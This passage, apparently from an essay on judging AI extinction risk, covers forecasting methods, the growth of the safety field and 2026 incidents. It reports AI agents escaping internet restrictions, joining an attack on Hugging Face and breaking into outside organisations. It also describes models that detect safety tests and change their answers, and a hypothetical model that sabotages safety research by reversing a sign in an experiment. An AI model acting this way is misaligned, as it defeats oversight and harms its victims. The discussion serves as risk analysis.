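AI researchers likewise see within days whether a change in training a current model worked, so their hunches about whether a safety method will still work on the next model deserve some trust. Their hunches about the fate of humanity deserve less, whether hopeful or fearful. According to TechCentral.ie, Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, has said that more senior employees are in general more concerned. Senior people probably know more about unreleased models and the company's plans, so his remark is modest evidence for concern. It also counts against optimism based on respect for those same people.

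Forecasters normally learn by tying a forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting, a method that Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. That won't work for extinction, but Harford points out that people can observe smaller losses of money and life from AI, and might learn from them about the larger risks. Someone who has correctly forecast a series of AI accidents, and how companies responded to them, would have a better claim to a trustworthy gut feeling than either camp has now.

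### Success without much competence

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has a hopeful view that depends little on confidence in capable people. In 2023 he argued for what he called "success without dignity", giving humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and nobody in it had a surprising new idea.

In the first stage of his story, developers build AI of roughly human ability and manage to align it. He thought aligning it might be very hard or might take almost no effort. A model that has learned from huge amounts of human writing would already have a concept like "do what my supervisor is hoping for", and a little more training might be enough to make it act on that concept. Simple precautions could help, such as training some AIs to look for evidence that others are dangerous, or provoking a model to misbehave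 and then training it not to.

In the second stage, people have to stop anyone from deploying a worse AI. By then, Karnofsky supposed, well-behaved AIs would greatly outnumber misaligned ones and could do safety research. They might find a cheap alignment method that also works for more capable systems. They might demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments impose strict monitoring, or they might become so good at repairing security holes that even very capable AIs can be contained.

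Karnofsky expected companies and governments to handle the transition to superintelligence badly. But he said that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from up close, and cited the eradication of smallpox as one example of people overcoming a global threat. Flawed protection can still work, just as a bed net with large holes can still keep someone from getting malaria.

He discussed three objections. AI might go from human level to far beyond it too fast for the human-level stage to help, even human-level AI might have dangerous goals, and a few misaligned AIs might be able to do terrible damage even if outnumbered. He considered each less than 50% likely, but the chance that at least one is right could still be high. If each had a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, that chance would be 78%. It would be lower if the objections tend to be right or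 wrong together, and one of them being right wouldn't make disaster certain. One of his favourable signs has also weakened. In 2023 the most capable models had received only a little training by reward. He guessed that developers would later rely more on rewarding results over long tasks, which leaves more room for a model to learn deception, and they have since done so.

His claim was modest, since a better than 10% chance of success is compatible with an 80% chance of takeover. He also wrote that he did not mean to make anyone relax. He thought the outcome was uncertain enough for every bit of extra work to matter.

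### Too many faults to fix one at a time

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks humanity is so badly prepared that a bit of extra work hardly changes its chances. His reasoning uses the logistic curve, the S-shaped graph that converts odds into probabilities. An improvement multiplies the odds of success, and its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. If an improvement makes the odds five times better, the results are:

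| Chance of success before | After |
|---|---|
| 50% | 83% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% |

The last row is close to an example in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue Yudkowsky published in 2017. An investor named Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to help a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries. The company's head, Mr. Topaz, is clever and has made real advances in drone technology, but he plans to think about security after the prototype works. Coral puts the odds against a secure product at a million to one and says tactful advice might lower them to 200,000 to one.

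The dialogue directly challenges confidence in capable people. Coral believes that seeing how a system could fail is a separate talent from intelligence or programming skill, and that people without it can't recognise who has it, so they hire the wrong experts. One adviser isn't enough, because a secure operating system would need about three experienced specialists working full-time with high authority, one of them a co-founder. Security would also take at least two more years or 50% more time, whichever is less, and a careless competitor with the same tools could always go faster. Skill, authority, time and adoption by competitors are all on the list of assumptions behind confidence in capable people.

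AISafety.info's *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* explains that Yudkowsky believes the response to AI is inadequate in so many ways that people would have to improve several at once before their chance of survival rose noticeably from about 0%. The arithmetic supports this if the starting point is right. From a 0.1% chance of success, one fivefold improvement in the odds gives 0.5%, a second gives 2.4%, a third 11%, a fourth 38% and a fifth 76%. The early improvements barely raise the chance, but the later ones would achieve little without them. That may be why Yudkowsky, despite his pessimism, welcomes a change in public opinion, which could improve many things together. After Coxon resigned, Yudkowsky named the day “Coxon Day” and, according to Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026), stressed that it was not too late to change course.

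The argument's weak point is its starting odds. The drone company run by a man who ignores security is fictional, and its million-to-one odds are assumed. The curve is equally consistent with the view of Karnofsky, who said he didn't think humanity was stuck at the bottom of it. The main disagreement is about the problem itself. If the first human-level AIs are fairly easy to align and stay near human level for a while, an ordinary effort has a real chance of succeeding. If the first dangerous system is already far beyond its makers, and a safety method has to work the first time, success requires high standards in many areas at once.

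Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky is much reassured by the presence of talented people. Karnofsky can imagine success with a poor effort, and Yudkowsky can imagine failure with many brilliant people at work. Each possibility moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, which makes the presence of talent weaker evidence that the transition will go well.

### Gowers tests his own reassurance

Until recently, Gowers worried more about climate change than about extinction from AI. He knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought about AI much less than they had. He admits that part of him was avoiding the subject. He wondered how he could look his small grandson in the face if he believed there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years and wasn't making a big effort to reduce that chance. He had once left Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* unread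 for a similar reason, after someone told him that nobody could read it and stay a meat-eater.

Gowers's unusually candid account describes a lack of worry that carries no information about the risk. He would have avoided the subject whether the risk was 0.1% or 50%, so the likelihood ratio was about 1. In *Facing ai extinction* (2023), an AI researcher describes a related mistake, which was to assume that colleagues must have good reasons for not worrying about extinction. After ten years in the field, the researcher decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical. This kind of confidence can spread through a profession if everyone assumes that someone else has checked.

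Gowers began checking when Tsimerman asked him to join the advisory panel of his new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He sorts arguments into layers. The first is whatever comes to mind when someone starts thinking about a question, the second is the usual replies, the third is the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 he had recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. He mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill us, and that it was far from clear that AI has any. He now says his objections were basically first-layer arguments, the sort that make people who have studied the subject roll their eyes.

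He then looked for the replies. He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he had long resisted, within 24 hours, and learned details of the Hugging Face attack that disturbed him. He still says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. Yudkowsky and Soares are two of the most pessimistic people in the field and their book is one-sided, so a careful reader would follow it with the best case against their view.

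The same layers apply to confidence in capable people. "Smart people are working on it" belongs to the first layer. The usual reply is that smart people would also be working on it in the years before a disaster. A good answer would have to name an achievement of theirs that would be unlikely if things were going to end badly.

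## What the AI safety effort shows so far

Several years of work on AI safety and a turbulent 2026 provide many facts to which that test can be applied. Optimists and pessimists can both find support in most of those facts.

### People and money

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, argued that the effort to align AI was inadequate. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers. Roughly seven of OpenAI's 400 or so employees worked on aligning systems smarter than humans. He thought most research elsewhere avoided the central difficulty. Companies trained models by having people rate their answers, which stops working once people can't tell good answers from bad ones. For example, if a very capable model gives a shop owner a business plan with thousands of lines of code, she can't check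 whether it would break the law.

Aschenbrenner was nevertheless optimistic. He thought so little effort had gone into alignment that the lack of progress was almost no evidence about how hard the problem was. By the same reasoning, as the effort grows, a continued lack of progress becomes stronger evidence that the problem is hard.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, and the number of people in policy, governance and advocacy rose from 100 to 500. The count is rough because, as commenters pointed out, it leaves out university researchers who don't call their work AI safety and includes some institutes with much broader interests. A researcher at one of these institutes, which was listed with 25 people, thought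 that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

Capability research has grown too, by 30–40% a year according to one commenter's estimate. At 35%, the 100,000 capability researchers Aschenbrenner guessed there were would have become about 246,000 in three years. The number of technical safety researchers doubled in that time, but the ratio of capability to safety researchers would still have risen from about 330 to 1 to about 410 to 1. The exact ratios are unreliable because they depend on his guess, but the doubling doesn't show that safety is catching up.

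The companies don't publish such figures. For a Bloomberg column of March 2026, which Mint ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. The first three companies called the estimates too low but wouldn't give their own. Anthropic, credited with 119, said safety was part of all its key teams' work. The 373 also include people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, so the number working on the safety of systems smarter than their overseers is probably much smaller.

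Philanthropic money is growing faster than the workforce. The figures in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Some of the money appears twice because funders give to one another, and part of the 2026 total is a half-year figure doubled. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people.

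These sums are still small compared with the money for building AI. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that 29 new research companies raised $23 billion within two years. One of the best-known new companies, Safe Superintelligence, has reportedly raised $8 billion in all and promises to advance AI capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Its funding could count as safety money or capability money, depending on whether it keeps that promise.

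How companies divide their computing power may be more informative, because they have too little of it and must choose what to use it for. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6–12%, depending on the type of research, but EconoTimes interprets the 12% as the share of research compute that AI-driven work used. For comparison, OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research under a new team, and dissolved the team within a year.

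More money may not help much in the short run. In memos written for the February 2026 security summit, safety leaders broadly agreed that the field is short of talent rather than funding. Training programmes produce many young researchers, but there are too few experienced ones to supervise them. One attendee complained that most AI safety fellowships serve as internships for the AI companies. The organisers also asked respondents to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy ranked highest, while only 15% of respondents chose technical research.

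None of this growth should move an estimate far, since the field would probably have grown before a disaster as well.

### Research by AI on AI safety

If experienced people are scarce, AI systems might do some of their work. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research themselves) mitigated all ten of the failures they were set to fix. This is a strong result, and Laplace's rule of succession would give them an 11/12 (92%) chance of mitigating the next failure of the same kind.

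The words "of the same kind" matter because people had already identified each target failure and could check whether it became less common. A system smarter than its overseers might fail in ways they don't recognise, and they could then mistake a hidden fault for a repaired one. Mitigation also only reduces a fault, which is not enough if a single failure would be irreversible.

The hope is to reach superintelligence in small steps, with each generation of aligned AI helping to align a slightly more capable one. In an earlier online exchange with an optimist who made this argument, Evan Hubinger agreed that this was the main plan and had a reasonable chance of working. He also said that current models were quite well aligned and that the current level of investment was working for now. But he worried that a misaligned model could ruin the plan even if it couldn't take over the world, by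 sabotaging safety research so that the next model shared its goals instead of ours. This might only require reversing a sign in an experiment, which a model could do with little visible reasoning for its overseers to find.

The study is therefore good news about how much safety research AI can do, but it also makes Hubinger's scenario more relevant, because a model that does more of the research has more chances to corrupt it.

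The two sides also disagreed about whether the steps are getting bigger. Hubinger argued that progress is exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. A third participant replied that this depends on how progress is measured. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially, but scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen roughly in a straight line. The underlying dispute was about how much harder each model is to supervise than the last, which neither measure tracks.

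The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave two other reasons for doubt in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). First, he expected no pause between the arrival of AI that can do expert safety research and the widespread use of powerful AI agents, so there would be no time to solve the problem before deployment. Second, he thought safety would require many layers of protection, some built years ahead, rather than one brilliant idea. For example, finding a flaw in a phone's software helps only if the phone can already receive secure updates.

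His first prediction fits what has happened at Anthropic. The company says that its model Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that this means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. If only about 6% of the research compute goes to safety, AI is speeding up the development of more capable models while also helping to make them safe.

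### Self-ratings and outside grades

Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale, which none of its models had reached before. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes concerns that Astra's misaligned behaviour is harder to monitor. Anthropic's risk report was more reassuring. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

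OpenAI's rating is credible because the company would have preferred a lower one. Optimists can say the rating worked, since OpenAI restricted access to the model's strongest abilities, while pessimists can say that OpenAI began releasing the model only two days after announcing that it had OpenAI's highest danger rating. Anthropic's report of low risk from today's models is compatible with almost any estimate for superintelligence, as Hubinger's own views show.

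All of these ratings depend on tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. In December, the AIAIAI.FYI news feed *AI safety* carried a report that OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.2, or nearly 5, in favour of safety. If the dangerous model recognises half of the tests and always passes those, its overall pass rate rises to 60% and the ratio falls to 1.6.

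The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has criticised the industry for years, published the latest outside grades for AI companies in its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies using public information and the companies' own answers. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed (Min, 2026, *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*). Anthropic led in five of the six categories (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*).

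NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* adds that no company got an A in any category. The report called efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate", though it acknowledged some constructive attempts. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, so their low grades may partly reflect missing answers. Mistral objected that the criteria don't suit companies that let users download and modify their models.

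A C+ is hard to interpret, because nobody knows what grade would be enough. The failing grades matter more, because every leading developer has to get safety right. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped "red lines", the levels of risk at which they had said they would stop development. That finding doesn't depend on how strictly the experts graded.

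### What insiders admit

Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control is probably the strongest single piece of evidence for pessimism. He leads the work that would produce such a plan and had no obvious reason to understate its progress. Paul Christiano says he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment becomes more robust, which is why the missing plan matters.

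Both statements are compatible with a good outcome. Medical researchers usually have no cure until shortly before they find one, so we would often have no plan today even if the transition were going to end well. The lack of a plan is a worse sign the less time is left. Having no plan in 2026 is normal if superintelligence is 20 years away, but alarming if AI systems could fully automate AI research within months, as Christiano thinks possible.

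The people who made the admissions also have some power to act on them. Christiano expects disaster on the present course. He has joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, Axios reports, so he now has a say in changing that course. The Challenger engineers had no such position. But Christiano is one member of a board, and a company can appoint a critic without following his advice.

Departures are harder to interpret. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February over its advertising plans, the same week that Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, resigned. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left too. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes Robinson's view that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that new rules won't help without a change of culture.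 OpenAI also fired three safety researchers the week Robinson left.

A warning from Robinson deserves more weight than one from an outsider, because he saw how OpenAI prepared its safety reports. But his main worries are not existential, so his warning is much better evidence of how careful OpenAI is than of the risk of extinction. The resignations also leave the companies with fewer people willing to object, which harms the safety effort even if the warnings help it.

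### The incidents and the pauses

METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged messages when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. In a letter to Congress, the company said a faulty test setup explained the break-ins better than misaligned goals did, but Mowshowitz notes that it later retreated from the letter.

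OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks and holding back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

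A pessimist would conclude that companies can't control their current systems, which are far weaker than superintelligence. Two leading developers had similar failures within months of each other, so the cause is probably not one careless team. OpenAI also resumed its largest run after strengthening its controls, and an agent escaped other restrictions about three weeks later.

An optimist would say the incidents worked as a warning. The harm was limited, outsiders investigated, and OpenAI gave up training time and a release that would have earned money. Such restraint is new. Mint reported as recently as March that former employees of AI companies said they had rarely seen one hold back a model over safety concerns. OpenAI stopped because of its incidents, unlike NASA's managers, who took the damaged O-rings as proof of a safety margin and kept launching.

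The order of events helps decide between the readings. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, disclosed it on the 16th, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. In September, OpenAI itself caught the agent and stopped the run. This looks like an improvement, but these are only two cases, and nobody can count unnoticed escapes.

People caught these agents because the agents made little effort to behave well while waiting for a chance to win. The incidents therefore show how companies respond to visible misbehaviour, but they are only weak evidence of how companies would cope with a system that hides its aims.

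### Promises and calls to slow down

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development on its own if it couldn't make its models adequately safe. Critics saw this as abandoning a promise just when the company might have had to keep it. A reasonable defence is that if one careful company stops and its rivals don't, the least careful developer may reach superintelligence first, so a promise to stop alone could make things worse. But the defence has little value as evidence, because a company that just wanted to keep going would probably say the same thing.

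Dario Amodei answered a critic of Anthropic's record by listing costly decisions the company had made. The list, as summarised by Mowshowitz, includes delaying the model Mythos, supporting limits on chip exports, and clashing with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive, but thinks outside pressures forced the company to make several of them. The critic's own list included $500 billion in deals for computing power, nearly 300 times what the funders in the bulletin expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

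On 12 September Amodei called for regulation and a slowdown across the industry, and Sam Altman also urged a slower pace. Ghaffary reports that Altman and Jensen Huang think companies can pace themselves safely without new rules, and that President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax". Such statements are easy to make, because agreeing to slow down if everyone else does commits a company to nothing until somebody organises the slowdown. Anthropic's promise to admit outside examiners goes further. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, which would let the examiners verify whether the company does what it says.

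In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that auditors verify how AI companies use their computing power, and that the companies then move much of it from capability research to safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by one year. They think this delay would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

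Optimists can point to what chief executives, safety staff and some politicians now say publicly, which few would have said in 2023. But the companies have hardly slowed down, apart from OpenAI's temporary pauses, and this supports a more pessimistic view.

### The same evidence for two readers

The table shows how an optimist and a pessimist who both start at even odds of a good transition might update on all the evidence above. A ratio above 1 favours a good transition. The ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, and readers should replace them with their own.

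| Evidence | Optimist's ratio | Optimist's estimate so far | Pessimist's ratio | Pessimist's estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people and money | 1.2 | 55% | 1.0 | 50% |
| Automated researchers mitigate ten failures out of ten | 1.5 | 64% | 1.1 | 52% |
| Self-ratings and outside grades | 1.0 | 64% | 0.8 | 47% |
| No plan for controlling superintelligence | 0.8 | 59% | 0.5 | 31% |
| Incidents, pauses and the shelved release | 1.3 | 65% | 0.5 | 18% |
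| Dropped pledge and calls to slow down | 1.2 | 69% | 0.7 | 13% |

The optimist's ratios multiply to about 2.25 and the pessimist's to about 0.15, so the optimist ends at 69% and the pessimist at 13%. They agree about every event in the table, and no single ratio is extreme. Both even count the automated researchers as good news and the missing plan as bad.

They disagree mainly about the incidents. The optimist thinks limited accidents followed by costly pauses would occur in 65% of cases that end well and 50% of those that end badly, a ratio of 1.3. He expects accidents in either case, and thinks a company on the way to disaster would often have carried on without pausing. The pessimist thinks such a loss of control would occur in 40% of good cases and 80% of bad ones, a ratio of 0.5. She gives the pauses little credit because the companies intend to resume. If both used a ratio of 0.8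 for this row, they would end at 58% and 20%, still far apart but much closer than they are now.

The incidents, the pauses and the shelved release share one row of the table because they are linked. The same training methods may have caused several of the incidents, and a pause is much less surprising once an incident has happened. The two readers could instead count five separate events: the attack on Hugging Face, the Anthropic break-ins, the September escape, the training pauses and the shelved release. If each reader then applied the same ratio five times, the optimist would end at 87% and the pessimist at 1%, even though neither had learned anything new.

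Other rows also overlap. The index's low grades partly reflect the dropped red lines, which include Anthropic's pledge, and Hubinger's admission helps to explain the calls to slow down. A careful forecaster would therefore move some of the ratios closer to 1, which would bring both readers' estimates back towards 50%.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began at a 90% chance of a good transition would end at 95% with the optimist's ratios and 58% with the pessimist's. The starting estimate shouldn't already reflect these events, as Christiano's November figures do.

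The two readers can also agree now on what evidence should bring their estimates closer together. If a company's own monitoring catches the next serious escape before anyone outside the company is harmed, and the fix still works on a much more capable model, the pessimist should raise her 0.5. If the next warning again comes from a victim, the optimist should lower his 1.3, probably to below 1.

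## Testing an estimate before the outcome is known

The optimist who ends at a 69% chance of a good transition and the pessimist who ends at 13% can't both have weighed the evidence correctly. Forecasters usually settle such disputes by waiting for the outcome and scoring everyone's predictions. That doesn't work for extinction, so researchers have looked for tests they can apply sooner.

### Scoring a forecast

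The most common score is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

score = (*p* − outcome)²

where *p* is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. A single score says little, so people average many of them. Some questions are also harder than others. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that this public forecasting site ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd.

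The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by saying what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, her expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Some other sensible-looking scores lack this property. If the score were the distance between *p* and the outcome, someone who believed 10% would do best by reporting 0%.

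The Brier score has the same fault for forecasts of extinction, because people can calculate it only if they survive. The only possible score is *p*², where *p* is the reported probability of extinction, so forecasters get the best score by reporting 0%, whatever they believe. Jensen Huang's 0% would get a perfect score after every decade that people survive.

A safe decade is still evidence, but not much. Suppose one forecaster said 10% and another 1%, and a listener thought each equally likely to be right. Survival had a probability of 90% on the first view and 99% on the second, so the first forecaster's share of the listener's belief becomes

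0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%

The listener's odds between the two forecasters have moved from 50:50 to about 48:52. If both kept giving the same estimates, the second would become ten times as credible as the first after about 24 safe decades in a row.

Engineers have a partial way around this problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a nuclear accident down into smaller, observable events. An engineer can check how often a valve fails without waiting for a meltdown. But the method assumes that people can list the ways a system might fail, and they mostly can't do this for AI systems that work in open-ended settings. The paper therefore includes checking AI risk models among the field's open problems. The tests that forecasters now use all check something other than the estimate itself.

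### Accuracy on short-range questions

If someone has forecast AI well over three years, her estimate for 2100 may deserve more trust. The 2022 tournament allows a first check, because its 172 questions included short-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 that had been settled by mid-2025. Several were about AI. On the four that concerned benchmarks, the participants had thought the actual results unlikely:

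| What happened | Probability from experts | From superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

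Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Both overestimated progress in carbon capture, so they weren't simply too cautious about technology in general. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

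The table favours the experts, but probably only modestly. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the four results were independent. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one result than to four, and a fair ratio is probably around 2 to 4. The results are also evidence about who understands AI progress, and someone can understand progress well and still misjudge the danger.

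Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The groups' median forecasts were much more accurate than a typical individual's.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero, so neither the more worried camp nor the less worried one can claim to have the better forecasters.

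However, the check might well have missed a real link. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and such questions barely separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose one person gives 1% and another 0.1% to each of 38 independent events, and none happens. The likelihood ratio in favour of the second person is (0.999/0.99)³⁸, or about 1.4. Judging forecasts of extinction requires roughly the same comparison, because the dispute is about small probabilities of something that has never happened.

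More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Until then, few forecasts can be checked against outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this shortage of settled forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

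Forecasters don't seem to have fully corrected their mistake about AI progress. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. Forecasters who have erred in the same direction for four years should adjust for it, and a reader can make the adjustment for them by giving their forecasts for fast progress more weight than they do.

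Skill at forecasting benchmarks may not carry over to forecasting catastrophe. Extending the trend in a benchmark's published scores often works, but a catastrophe has no such history and depends on things a benchmark doesn't measure, such as whether an AI hides its aims and how governments respond to accidents. Errors in the two kinds of forecast can even have opposite effects on an estimate of risk. Suppose someone in 2022 expected AI to reach gold-medal mathematics around 2040, and expected an AI that good at mathematics to be an immediate threat. Both expectations were wrong, so she should now expect dangerous abilities sooner but attach less danger to skill at mathematics alone.

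### Rewarding agreement with other good forecasters

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes tournaments that score forecasts on short-range questions and experiment with other methods for long-range ones. One such method is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues developed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody can settle in time. The organisers divide forecasters with strong track records into two separate groups, then reward each person for being close to the other group's median forecast.

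Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with the other group is intended to encourage honest effort. A forecaster who expects the other group to research a question carefully can best predict its answer by doing the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the Schelling point, the answer people converge on without talking to each other because each expects the others to choose it.

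When forecasters are rewarded for agreeing, a lazy answer can be a Schelling point too. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these answers is stable, since anyone who switches alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work, and everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer, only 500 million is stable. The method therefore needs forecasters with a reputation for effort.

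Forecasters might also ignore facts that they think the other group has missed. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of a team's 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding a given fact, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has found it can safely use it.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring by asking 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. They told one group that a $100 prize would go to the most accurate forecasters, as measured by Brier score. They told the reciprocal scoring group that the prize would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win only by lottery. On the main measure, which used each person's middle estimate, the Brier and reciprocal scoring groups were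 equally accurate and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier group but still beat the lottery group.

This is good evidence that the method makes people try as hard as an ordinary accuracy prize does, but weak evidence that it finds the truth about extinction. The superforecasters participants tried to match had good information about a date less than four weeks away, and their answers were probably close to right. Karger and colleagues also had two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimate how many COVID-19 deaths various US policies would prevent. They consider the resulting ranking sound even in hindsight, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies that governments didn't adopt.

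The method's main weakness is an error that everyone shares. In the mathematical model behind it, each forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize, and reports a weighted average of her own belief and the answer she expects from the others. The model assumes that everybody's information is right on average, in which case the two agree. Suppose instead that a forecaster believes the risk of extinction is 20% but expects the other group to say 1%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she reports

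0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%

The organisers never learn most of what she knows. If she doesn't notice the shared error, the result is no better, because both groups give the same wrong answer and get excellent scores for it.

The 2022 tournament shows that this can happen. Reciprocal scoring would have ranked someone who gave a 60% chance of a mathematics gold medal by July 2025 among the worst forecasters on that question, because her estimate would have been far from both groups' forecasts. That weakens the tournament's finding that the people who best predicted other participants' forecasts also gave the lowest risks. Surveys have also made 5% and 10% well-known estimates of AI risk, so two groups could easily agree on one of them without any analysis. I would use reciprocal scoring to encourage forecasters to work carefully, but not to decide between risk estimates of 0.4% and 20%.

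### Questions that would change the estimate

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in 2030, but the forecaster can say now which events by 2030 would change it. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts, most of them already worried about AI, and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named fairly likely events that would substantially change the estimate. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with exact conditions. A conditional tree links such events, and each path through it ends in the estimate a forecaster would hold if the events on that path happened.

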